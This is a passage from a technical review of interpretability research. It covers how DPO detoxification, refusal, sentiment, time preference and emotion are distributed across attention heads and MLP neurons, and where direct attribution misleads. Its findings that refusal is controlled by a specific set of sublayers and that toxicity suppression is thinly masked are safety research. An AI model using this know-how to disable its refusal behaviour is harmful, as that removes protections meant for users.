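| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 aligned neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
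| Share of DPO's reduction, four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| All other neurons patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

Patching the four groups reduces toxicity more than DPO does in GPT-2 and Mistral, but less in Llama and Gemma. The paper's appendix gives Mistral's DPO score as 0.221, which doesn't change the ranking. Yang and colleagues attribute the better results to leaving out the neurons that had shifted in the wrong direction. The weaker results may come from DPO's slight changes to the attention weights, because patching MLP neurons to fixed averages can't reproduce the effects of those changes.

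### What the selection builds in

A neuron enters one of the four groups only if DPO reduced its projection. The favourable entries of a long list can add up to a large total even when the net is small. In the previous section's list of 10,000 invented contributions, the favourable entries totalled 215 and the net was 30. Since steering had already shown that movement along the probe affects toxicity, a strong joint effect from the four groups is to be expected.

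Holding the other half of the MLP neurons at fixed averages made all four models more toxic (last row of the table). This rules out the worry that patching made the text blander merely by fixing about half of the neurons. In GPT-2 the patch also badly damaged the model's language, so its score of 0.853 is harder to interpret.

Yang and colleagues also report that activations fall in the toxic-aligned groups and rise in the opposite ones, but both findings follow from how the groups were defined. If write vectors barely change, $\Delta_i$ can be positive only when $m_i$ falls for a neuron with $v_i \cdot u > 0$ or rises for one with $v_i \cdot u < 0$, so the same pattern would appear for any training run.

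The group sizes are also close to what chance would give. If alignments and shifts were random, and activations were positive half the time, each group would hold 25% of the selected neurons, and Llama's four groups hold between 24.4% and 25.5%. TP and AN, the two groups whose activations move towards zero, together hold more than half of the selected neurons in every model, with 51% in Llama, 57% in Gemma, 58% in GPT-2 and 60% in Mistral. The models rank in the same order by the correlation between a neuron's shift and its original activation, which runs from 0.03 to 0.35. A slight general shrinking of activations would produce both patterns. The paper regards the correlation as a probable statistical artefact, so the uneven groups may have little to do with toxicity.

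For a typical neuron, even the label "toxic-aligned" means little. In a check on GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the single probe with three perpendicular directions computed from the 128 most toxic write vectors. The directions correspond to curses, milder insults and sexual terms. The team found that 74.7% of all write vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, and concluded that the groups don't carry over to a toxic subspace. If each vector's signs on the three directions were random, they would disagree 75% of the time. Most of these neurons seem to have no consistent relation to toxicity, and the probe assigns them to a side by the sign of a number close to zero.

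### Why 3% may be too low

The selection problem weakens the case for diffuse writing, but the low shares for the 256 neurons also need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues patched the groups into Llama one after another. The toxicity score fell by 0.008 with TP, then by a further 0.023 with AN, 0.074 with TN and 0.113 with AP. According to the paper, the four groups reduce the projection by about the same amount, so the later patches lowered the score much more than the first for about the same movement along the probe. The score seems to respond weakly until the residual stream has moved some distance.

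This affects the result for the toxic neurons. Llama's whole TP group contains about 61,000 neurons and accounts for a quarter of the selected reduction, but patching it alone gave 3.1% of DPO's effect, the same as patching the 256 aligned neurons. Because the test gave the same result for two such different sets, it is a poor measure of how much either contributes. Patching every changed neuron except the 256 would show whether those 256 matter once the rest have changed.

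In Mistral, patching the TP group of around 71,000 neurons lowered the score by 0.005. Patching just the 256 aligned neurons lowered it by 0.052, about ten times as much.

### A test that doesn't use the trained model

Yang and colleagues avoided the selection problem in another experiment. They sorted the original model's neurons by the same two signs, without using any information about how DPO had changed them. In each group they took the 55% of neurons best aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% of its size in the direction that reduces toxicity. The toxicity scores were 0.203 for GPT-2, 0.241 for Llama, 0.216 for Gemma and 0.125 for Mistral, which match or beat DPO in every model. However, this method reduced how well the text matched real Wikipedia continuations somewhat more than DPO did.

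A 1% change is enough because all the changes push the same way. Together they reduce the output along the probe by about 1% of the sum of these neurons' absolute contributions to it. The experiment is good evidence that tiny shifts across half of the MLP neurons can make a model less toxic. It doesn't show that DPO works this way, because DPO's own shifts mostly cancel each other. The edit also used no information about toxicity except a direction, so it is a form of steering applied through the neurons.

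### What training changed and what the model does

Both papers break down what training changed, so the original model might write toxicity through quite different neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are spread out because of the training objective, since preference training usually penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions, and many tiny changes incur a smaller penalty than a few large ones. They contrast this with an earlier study of fine-tuning without the penalty, which found localised changes in late layers. If they are right, training could make small changes across many neurons even if only a few neurons write toxicity in the original model.

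Neither paper tests the idea by varying the penalty. Yang and colleagues used different penalty strengths for different models, but Gemma and Mistral had the same setting, and the share for the 256 neurons was 2.5% in Gemma and 16.5% in Mistral.

Yang and colleagues trained the probe on the final layer and scored neurons in every layer against it. An early neuron may affect toxicity mainly by changing what later layers compute, and scoring it against a final-layer direction misses that effect. They note that this may partly explain why the measured reduction grows with depth.

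### Related work from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly examined where toxicity or safety sits in a model, rather than how DPO's effect is divided among neurons. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) compares neuron activations on toxic and non-toxic text. In Qwen-2.5, the differences are sparse and strongest in the MLPs of layers 1 to 5, where a small subset of neurons dominates. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they are in late layers, in both attention and MLP blocks. Editing MLP components in the Llama model lowered measured toxicity by 5.6 percentage points, while editing attention alone raised it by 3.6. This is evidence that a model can detect toxicity with a small set of neurons. However, the method ranks neurons by how much their activations differ, not by what they write, so it provides little evidence about which neurons write a toxicity direction.

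Work on other safety traits also reports small sets of neurons. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) identifies the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations best separate harmful from benign requests, and changing them alters whether a chat model refuses. In base models, the same procedure finds neurons with similar activation differences, but changing them doesn't affect refusal. The paper concludes that fine-tuning creates a sparse refusal mechanism, which is nearly the opposite of the toxicity result. The neuron counts differ less than the conclusions do, because 0.1% of the neurons in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B is about 460, more than the 256 that Yang and colleagues found insufficient. The tests also differ, since a small set of neurons can control a behaviour without accounting for most of what training changed.

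A small set of neurons can still be spread across many layers. *NeuronTune* (2025) selects 2,000 safety neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fewer than one neuron in 200, and finds them in all 32 layers.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) still cites the 2024 account by Lee and colleagues for the finding that toxicity reduction can bypass capabilities from pretraining. That part of their account has held up, since Yang and colleagues also found the original write vectors almost unchanged and describe the model's harmful abilities as thinly masked. But Yang and colleagues drew a different practical lesson, that if the masking is spread over the whole network, a small disturbance almost anywhere might undo it, and protecting a list of toxic neurons would not be enough.

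## Sentiment, refusal and time preference: a few heads and many neurons

The toxicity studies scored MLP neurons and mostly ignored attention heads. Studies of other concepts have examined both attention and MLPs, and they often find that a few heads or attention sublayers each write a lot along the concept direction, while the MLP contribution is spread over many smaller writes. The evidence for this pattern is strongest for refusal. For sentiment, the MLP contribution is mostly unmeasured. One study of emotions, however, found that a handful of neurons per layer accounted for most of the effect.

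### Nine heads for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and with two larger Pythia models. Their simplest prompts were one-line film reviews with a positive or negative adjective and verb, followed by the words "Conclusion: This movie is". They used five methods to compute a sentiment direction from 60 adjectives. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The highest was between the two standard methods, the mean difference and the logistic regression probe, which gave nearly the same direction for this concept.

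To find the heads, they replaced what one component passes to another with its value from a review of the opposite sentiment, and measured how much the model's preference for words like "great" over words like "terrible" changed. Four heads in layers 8 to 10 changed it by at least 5% through their direct effect on the answer. Three attend mainly to the adjective and the verb, and the fourth mainly to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Two heads in layer 7 had already copied sentiment to that word from the adjective and verb.

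A lower threshold added three more heads that behave in the same ways with weaker effects, for a total of nine out of 144. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of the predictions between positive and negative. Patching only the part of those values that lies along the sentiment direction flipped 58%, so the direction carries more than half of the circuit's effect.

All nine heads move information from one token to another, and in larger models this can take several steps. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of the characters feels about an invitation. Swapping what the heads read from the phrase about parties lowered the score for the correct answer by 38%, and swapping only what they read from the comma after the phrase lowered it by 37%. The model had stored about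 as much usable sentiment on the comma as on the words. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each phrase, the full stop ending the phrase mattered 15% more than the phrase itself.

### Neurons that handle negation

In a short appendix to the same study, Tigges and colleagues computed the cosine between each GPT-2 small neuron's write vector and the sentiment direction, and found an extremely heavy-tailed distribution. For random write vectors in a 768-dimensional stream, the cosines would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.036. The heavy tails mean that some neurons point along the sentiment axis far more closely than they would by chance.

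Four neurons from the tails turned out to be easy to interpret:

- Neuron 1605 in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation.
- Neuron 671 in layer 5 activates on negative words after contractions such as "didn't".
- Neuron 828 in layer 6 seems to activate on "however" and similar phrases after something negative.
- Neuron 1237 in layer 6 activates strongly on "but" after "not bad".

All four deal with context that changes or reverses a word's sentiment. This fits another of their measurements, on 27 examples of negated words such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it". The projection on the sentiment direction changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how they had computed the direction. They suspect that MLP blocks do much of this flipping.

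They also traced the "hesitate" neuron one step back, by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". The difference in its input came mainly from three attention heads and the MLP block in layer 2. Only a few neurons in that block mattered, including one that activates on "not", "no" and "don't".

This is good evidence that some neurons write sentiment for identifiable reasons, but weak evidence about how much of the direction they write, because a cosine leaves out how strongly a neuron activates. A neuron that responds only to "hesitate" after "not" contributes nothing to most reviews, however well aligned it is. If many neurons are this specialised, only a few could be writing sentiment in any one sentence even though very many do so across the language. Tigges and colleagues write that they studied heads almost exclusively, so they never measured the neurons' share.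 They also suspect that they missed part of the circuitry because the model distributes it across components.

### Refusal, sublayer by sublayer

In the small chat model Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues picked the eight attention heads with the highest attribution scores on harmful instructions, measured at the last token before the reply. These heads normally attend to the instruction, so they carry evidence of harm from the request to the place where the reply begins. In a case where the model failed to refuse, the heads attended elsewhere and wrote much less along the refusal direction. The researchers chose the cutoff of eight, so the list does not show how much the other heads and the MLP blocks contribute.

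Siu and colleagues examined every sublayer (attention block or MLP block) up to the layer where they read the refusal direction, which is near the middle of each of their four chat models. They first intervened on this direction in the residual stream and measured how much the model's refusals changed. Then they looked for a small set of earlier sublayers where the same kind of intervention would have nearly the same effect. Starting with all of them, they repeatedly dropped the sublayer that mattered least, and stopped when any further removal would reduce the effect by more than five percentage points.

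The table gives the sets they kept. The "excluded set" is everything they dropped, and the totals include the embedding, which they never kept.

| Model | Attention kept | MLP blocks kept | Total kept | Effect, kept set | Effect, excluded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |
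| Qwen3-4B | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Across the four models, the kept sets contain 13 of the 63 attention sublayers and 32 of the 63 MLP blocks. The MLP blocks come in long runs, and every model's set includes all the MLP blocks in the last five to eight layers before the direction is read. The attention sublayers are scattered, but they make the largest single contributions to the direction in all four models. The MLP contributions are smaller and more evenly spread over the layers.

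### Is refusal "not diffusely encoded"?

Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded" but comes from an identifiable mechanism. Several of their results support this. The excluded sets have almost no effect in Gemma and Phi. When they repeated the search with ties broken at random, a core of 8 to 12 sublayers remained, most of each set. Changing the stopping thresholds moved the effect on held-out prompts by at most five points.

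The kept sublayers write only 50–63% of the direction, which is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. The other 37–50% comes from sublayers that were each too weak to survive the pruning. Leaving out the embedding, which cancels, the average kept sublayer writes only one to four times as much as the average excluded one, depending on the model and on where the kept share falls within the 50–63% range. The contributions are therefore spread fairly evenly across sublayers.

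Both findings can be true, because behaviour can depend on only some of the components that write the direction. In Gemma the excluded set supplies at least 37% of the direction, yet intervening on it has an effect of 1.6%. A threshold in the behaviour may be part of the reason. Depth probably matters too, since most of the excluded MLP blocks are in early layers. If a researcher removes the signal there, later sublayers can still use other evidence of harm to write the direction again, which is a form of self-repair. Few sublayers follow the last blocks, so little can restore what an intervention on those blocks removes.

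The conclusion fits least well in Qwen and Mistral, where the excluded sublayers have the largest effects. In Qwen they still produce an effect of 34.6%, and Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal is more redundant in both models. A sublayer's attribution can also be a poor predictor of its importance. Qwen's MLP blocks in layers 12 and 14 write against the refusal direction, yet dropping one of them from the set would reduce the effect by about ten percentage points.

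Siu and colleagues also found that 51–54% of the residual stream's dimensions account for 95% of the refusal direction's squared length, and that interventions restricted to those dimensions work nearly as well as unrestricted ones. They take this as a sign that the direction lines up with particular coordinates. But a random direction, whose coordinates follow a bell curve, would need about 55% of its dimensions to reach 95%, so the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one. Their control experiment doesn't show that the direction lines up with particular coordinates either, because they rotated the direction at random without rotating the activations. This amounts to intervening along an unrelated direction, which should fail whether or not the dimensions are restricted.

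So a specific set of components in the middle layers controls refusal, with the largest effects coming from attention. Many sublayers help write the refusal direction. Because the study measures whole sublayers, and a single MLP block contains thousands of neurons, it can't show whether a few neurons or most of them account for each block's contribution.

### The largest writer and the largest total

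Although attention makes the largest single contributions to refusal, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* that MLPs contribute more in total. They studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They did not use a refusal direction. Instead they converted the residual stream at each stage into a score for every word in the vocabulary, as if the network ended there, and compared words typical of refusals, $\mathcal{R}$, with words typical of compliance, $\mathcal{C}$:

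$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $h$ is the stream and $z_r(h)$ is the score of word $r$. A sublayer's refusal writing is the change in this number when its output is added to the stream. Each change starts where the previous one ended, so the changes add up exactly to the total change over the network. They then subtracted the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones.

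Summed over layers, the MLP blocks' harm-selective writing exceeded that of attention in all 18 instruction-tuned models. Weng and colleagues also found that for every 100 units attention wrote towards refusal, it wrote 120 away from it, for a net of −20. For every 100 units the MLP blocks wrote towards refusal, they wrote 32 away from it, for a net of 68.

The largest single contribution can come from an attention sublayer even when the MLP blocks contribute more in total. Suppose two of ten attention sublayers write +6 and +3 along a direction, the other eight write −1 each, and ten MLP blocks write +1.2 each. The two largest contributions come from attention, but attention's net contribution is +1 and the MLP blocks' is +12.

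The two studies also cover different layers. Siu and colleagues examined only the layers up to about the middle of the network, where they had read their direction. In the instruction-tuned models that Weng and colleagues studied, a median of 64% of the positive MLP writing came from the last quarter of the layers. Their measure somewhat favours late layers because it reads the stream in terms of output words, and the stream may not yet be in that form halfway through the network.

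Weng and colleagues also compared each model before and after instruction tuning. The MLP blocks' net refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs, while attention's rose in only 12. Before tuning, the share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers was 23%. To check that the MLP blocks had not just started writing more strongly in general, they repeated the measurement with 16 control sets of words. After tuning, the blocks' positive writing towards refusal words was 4.2 times the typical amount for a control set, up from 1.1 times. The models' ability to recognise harm did not improve systematically. Linear probes could already tell harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and in all 36 models they did so better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs.

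### Time preference

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They patched one sublayer at a time on 71 pairs of prompts with explicit time horizons and measured how much each patch disrupted the model's choice. The four largest effects came from attention in layer 24, the MLP blocks in layers 35 and 31, and attention in layer 21, in that order. Gradient-based attribution, which approximates patching but needs less compute, gave a similar result on a different set of prompts, with a sharp peak at layer 24 and a smaller one across layers 31 to 35.

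Attention stands out in a couple of layers here too, and the MLP effect comes from a group of late blocks. The study counted whole sublayers, and at that level the MLP effect isn't thinly spread, because two individual MLP blocks rank above every attention sublayer except one. Patching also measures a component's effect on the choice, which may differ from what the component writes along a direction.

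A linear probe reads the model's preference best at layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy. The MLP blocks in layers 31 to 35 come later, so they can't have written the direction that the probe reads there. They more likely help turn a settled preference into an answer. Adding a steering vector worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22 it raised the odds of the long-term option relative to the short-term one by a factor of 3.4, and its effect fell sharply from layer 23 onwards.

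A single concept direction also describes time preference less well than it describes refusal. The model's representation of time horizons from seconds to centuries is curved, and the direction that encodes them shifts from one token to the next. This direction stabilizes only at the tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Over those few tokens, attention turns the graded horizon into a clear preference for one option.

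Layers 19 to 31 are not specific to time preference either. Probes trained on the same layers also predicted how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, with at least 95% accuracy, using a direction perpendicular to the one for time preference. Finding time preference in these layers is therefore less informative than it sounds.

### Emotion: two to four neurons per layer

The strongest evidence against thinly spread MLP writing comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*. They wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events without emotional vocabulary and instructed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to respond to each one in six different emotions. For every event they subtracted the average activation over the six versions, which removes the content of the event and leaves what differs between emotions. They then averaged over events to get one direction per emotion in every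 layer. Adding these directions to the residual stream produced the intended emotion in 91% of test cases without any instruction.

They ranked the neurons within each layer by direct feature attribution, averaged over the prompts. They scored each head causally, by setting only that head's output to zero and recording how far the projection on the emotion direction fell.

Wang and colleagues next ablated the top-ranked neurons in every layer at once, on new prompts, removing from 2 to 128 per layer. The projection fell sharply when they removed the first two to four neurons per layer, and removing more changed it little further. Ablating attention heads also caused a steep fall for the first few heads and then a plateau. They conclude that a few neurons and heads in each layer dominate.

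The ranking by contribution probably matters here. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier study chose emotion neurons by their activation patterns, and that switching them off had inconsistent or trivial effects.

"A few neurons" is less definite than it looks, partly because the experiment uses four neurons per layer in a 28-layer model, or 112 in total. That is only 0.05% of the model's neurons, but it is more than a handful, and the work is still divided among layers from the bottom of the network to the top.

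Second, the researchers summed the projections over all the layers. Removing neurons in an early layer lowers the stream's projection there and in later layers, so the total counts the same reduction several times and gives more weight to early neurons.

Third, the researchers didn't use the contrast form of attribution, which subtracts a neuron's contribution on prompts for the other emotions. Neurons that write along the anger direction regardless of the prompt's emotion can therefore rank high, and they could account for part of the early drop.

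Even with these reservations, the result differs from the one for toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B, where the 256 neurons best aligned with the probe reproduced 3% of the effect of training. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues broke down a model's response to an explicit instruction to be angry or afraid, while the toxicity study broke down the many tiny changes that fine-tuning had made.

### Why heads and MLP blocks might differ

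Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Refusal directions are usually computed from activations at a template token that is identical in every prompt. Before any attention has acted, the residual stream at that token is the same for harmful and harmless requests, and so is the output of any MLP block there. The first difference between the two classes must therefore come from a head, and MLP blocks can transform or amplify it only afterward.

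A few heads may be enough to carry information. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B keeps track of the next step in a multi-step programming task. They selected 122 heads, about 5% of the model's total, whose outputs carry that next step. They then blocked all the other heads from layer 20 upwards, about 93% of the heads in those layers, from reading the relevant part of the prompt. The model could still carry out the next step nearly as well as before. However, the selected heads were replaceable, since blocking only those 122 did little harm and performance fell sharply only when the researchers extended the block to 250 heads.

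The contrast between a few heads and many neurons also comes partly from how researchers divide up the network. GPT-2 small has 256 neurons for every attention head, so if heads and neurons each supplied half of a direction, the average neuron would contribute 1/256 as much as the average head. Each head can also write anywhere in a 64-dimensional subspace, while a neuron can write along only one axis.

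That can't be the whole explanation, because the same contrast appears in the refusal studies' sublayer counts. Each layer has exactly one attention sublayer and one MLP block, yet the MLP contributions are still more even than the attention contributions. One possibility is that successive MLP blocks each read the signal already in the stream and add a little more, which would produce the unbroken runs of late blocks that Siu and colleagues found.

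An experiment by Weng and colleagues supports part of this account. They intervened on attention in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal score, and then reset the later MLP blocks to their outputs from a run without the intervention. This removed much more of the shift than resetting the matching attention sublayers. The later MLP blocks therefore transmit a large part of earlier attention's effect on the refusal score. Because the researchers reset whole blocks, each block could rely on a few strong neurons, as in the emotion study, or on thousands of weak ones.

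## When direct attribution misleads

Direct attribution measures only what a component writes along one chosen direction, at one token position, in a run without interventions. It is the obvious way to find out whether an MLP block relies on a few strong neurons or on thousands of weak ones, but it can mislead. A poorly chosen direction can produce scores that have nothing to do with the concept. Interactions between components can also hide the most important component or spread its effect across the scores of many others.

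### Probe weights cancel noise

A linear probe's weights can be large in dimensions where the concept is absent, because the weights also cancel noise. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of the activity involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* with two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$. The second records only the distractor, $x_2 = d$. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$, equally large in magnitude even though the second channel contains no signal.

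The same thing can happen in a residual stream. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and three components write to it. Component A writes the concept signal $s$, which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, to the first dimension. Components B and C both write a distractor $d$, B to the first dimension and C to the second. The distractor is unrelated to the concept, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10. The table scores the components on one concept input where $d$ happens to be 10. (The probe keeps its original length, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

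| Component | Output | Score along the probe (1, −1) | Score along the mean difference (1, 0) | Class contrast, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | (10, 0) | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| C | (0, 10) | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | (11, 10) | +1 | +11 | +1 |

Along the probe, B and C each look ten times as important as A, and they cancel exactly. The difference-in-means direction removes C, but B still scores 10 and dominates the total. The contrast form of attribution, in the last column, removes both.

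These zeros hold only with unlimited data. With 100 inputs per class, chance makes the two averages of $d$ differ by about $10 \times \sqrt{2/100} = 1.4$. B and C would typically score around 1.4 along the probe, with opposite signs, while A scores 1. Pairing each concept prompt with one that differs only in the concept solves this, because $d$ is the same in both and cancels out.

A probe direction can lengthen the table of contributors even when components are scored by their contrasts. Any probe direction is the sum of a part along the mean difference and a part perpendicular to it. Because the components' contrasts add up to the mean difference, their scores along the perpendicular part add up to zero. The perpendicular part can therefore change individual components' scores and increase the gross contribution without changing the net.

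Most of a probe can be perpendicular to the mean difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will give the right answer when copied into a run that answers immediately. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern, which was nearly identical to the mean difference, was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. The net contribution along such a probe is therefore 23–30% of the distance between the class averages. If the components' outputs scatter about equally in all directions, the gross contribution stays the same, and the cancellation (gross divided by net) is three to four times as large as it would be along the mean difference.

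For existing probes, Haufe and colleagues propose computing an activation pattern by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, $a = \Sigma_x w$. The pattern shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each dimension. In another of their examples, the class averages differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier has weights $(1, 2)$ because the noise in the two channels is correlated. The corresponding pattern is proportional to $(1, 0)$. For the 150 probes, the pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99, so in practice a researcher can use the mean difference directly.

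Probe weights also depend more on the sample than mean differences do. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean differences. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from two halves of the same data. In one English test, the agreement was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for probe weights. In a Yoruba test with the same model, it was 0.11 and −0.02, so a mean difference can be unreliable too. A ranking of components along an unreliable direction partly reflects the choice of prompts.

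The mean difference can also mislead, because it includes anything that differs between the two sets of prompts. If the distractor in the example were 5 higher on concept inputs, the mean difference would be $(6, 5)$, and B and C would look like the main writers of the concept. The probe direction would still be $(1, -1)$. Matched prompts prevent this error too.

Yang and colleagues found a near-balance between neurons moving towards toxicity and neurons moving away from it. Some of that balance may come from dimensions that their probe uses only to cancel noise. Scoring the same neurons along the mean difference between toxic and harmless comments would show how much.

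### Components that trigger the writers

An important neuron may write nothing along the concept direction $u$. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 activates on harmful requests and writes along a direction perpendicular to $u$. In layers 10 to 20, 200 neurons respond to that signal, and each adds 0.05 along $u$. The attribution table has 200 equal entries adding up to 10, and the layer-5 neuron scores zero. Ablating that one neuron would remove the entire contribution of 10.

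The table correctly shows that the 200 neurons wrote the direction. But it measures only each component's direct effect, which is the change caused by altering that component while every other component keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the indirect effect, which comes from later components responding to the change. For the layer-5 neuron, the direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 10.

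*The Hydra Effect* measures each layer's total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect on the predicted token. The paper also notes that only components at the token position where the prediction is made can have a direct effect. Similarly, if a refusal direction is read at a template token after the instruction, every neuron activation at the harmful words has zero direct effect on it, however much the refusal depends on that activation.

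Measuring total effects can reveal very small sets of neurons with large effects. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single fact. They then set one neuron in Llama-3-8B, or two in each of the other models, to its value on the opposite statement. This reduced the models' preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 53–57%.

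The researchers describe this as the share of the effect that the neurons carry, but the swap reverses the neurons' signal instead of removing it. Swapping every activation in the model would completely reverse the preference, a change of 200%. On that scale, the one or two neurons account for 26–28%, which is still a lot in models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is indirect. The Llama neuron's write vector promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so it also affects the answer directly.

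One remedy is to take the direction that the writing components respond to and score earlier components against it, as Tigges and colleagues did for the "hesitate" neuron. In the example, the input weights of all 200 neurons would align with the same direction, and a single neuron would account for the signal along it. Another remedy is path patching, which changes a component's output only in the input to chosen later components, and so shows which route an effect takes.

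### Erasure

A later component can remove what an earlier one wrote. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple case. A component P adds $x$ to a score, and a later component N, which responds to P, adds $-0.7x$. With $x = 10$, the attribution table shows +10 for P and −7 for N, a net of 3 and a gross of 17. Ablating P also removes N's response, so the score falls by 3, not 10.

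Now suppose 70 neurons do the erasing, each adding −0.1. The table has 71 rows and a cancellation of 5.7, which looks like a small signal emerging from many opposing contributions. A researcher who reads the direction between P and the 70 neurons would see one writer and a signal of 10. Any component in those layers can use the full signal, even though the neurons later remove most of it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an attention head with this history in a four-layer model. They tracked the head's output $b$ through the stream $a$ with the projection ratio

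$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when it is gone. The ratio rose to about 1 after the head wrote in the first layer, stayed there through the second, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote against the first head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it.

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to the first head's output or opposing it by coincidence. They subtracted that output from the vectors that the six heads transform and copy, and the ratio then stayed at 0.91. About 85% of the erasure therefore depends on the six heads receiving the output.

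The erasure distorted attribution to the next token. Across the model's top two predictions in 30 text samples, the first head's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. In one prompt, about finding something in a cupboard, the model correctly predicted "bottom" after "either on the top or on the", and the first head had a substantial attribution score for that word. But its score stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, because what the head writes happens to align with "bottom" whatever the input. The scores of the other top-scoring heads changed sharply under the same test.

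This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues present it as a warning, not an estimate of how common the problem is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results with activation patching. The class contrast also avoids the problem with this head, because a constant write cancels out in the comparison, as does any constant response to it.

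The contrast doesn't correct for later components that erase the concept signal itself. *The Hydra Effect* reports that late MLP blocks often lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, and do so less when researchers ablate an attention layer that promotes that token. For a concept direction, it helps to calculate contributions at several layers and check whether opposing components still oppose the direction without the earlier writer's output. If they stop, a researcher can combine the writer and its erasers into one entry.

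### Self-repair

Erasure and self-repair can look the same in an ablation experiment. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates this with two toy models in which the result is $y = x + f$ and $x$ normally equals an input $u$. In the first, $f = -x$, so $f$ erases $x$ and $y$ is always 0. In the second, $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is set to zero, so $y$ is $u$ in both cases. Setting $x$ to zero therefore leaves $y$ unchanged in both models. Direct attribution distinguishes them because the scores of $x$ and $f$ are $u$ and $-u$ in the first model, and $u$ and 0 in the second.

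In the real model, the study found a mixture of the two. When the team ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP blocks erased less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score for the predicted token. The team had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause here, though earlier work had suggested it was.

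Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct next token's score when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

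Part of this repair requires no reaction from any component. Before a transformer turns the final stream into scores, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls from $S$ to a smaller $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. The change in the correct token's score is

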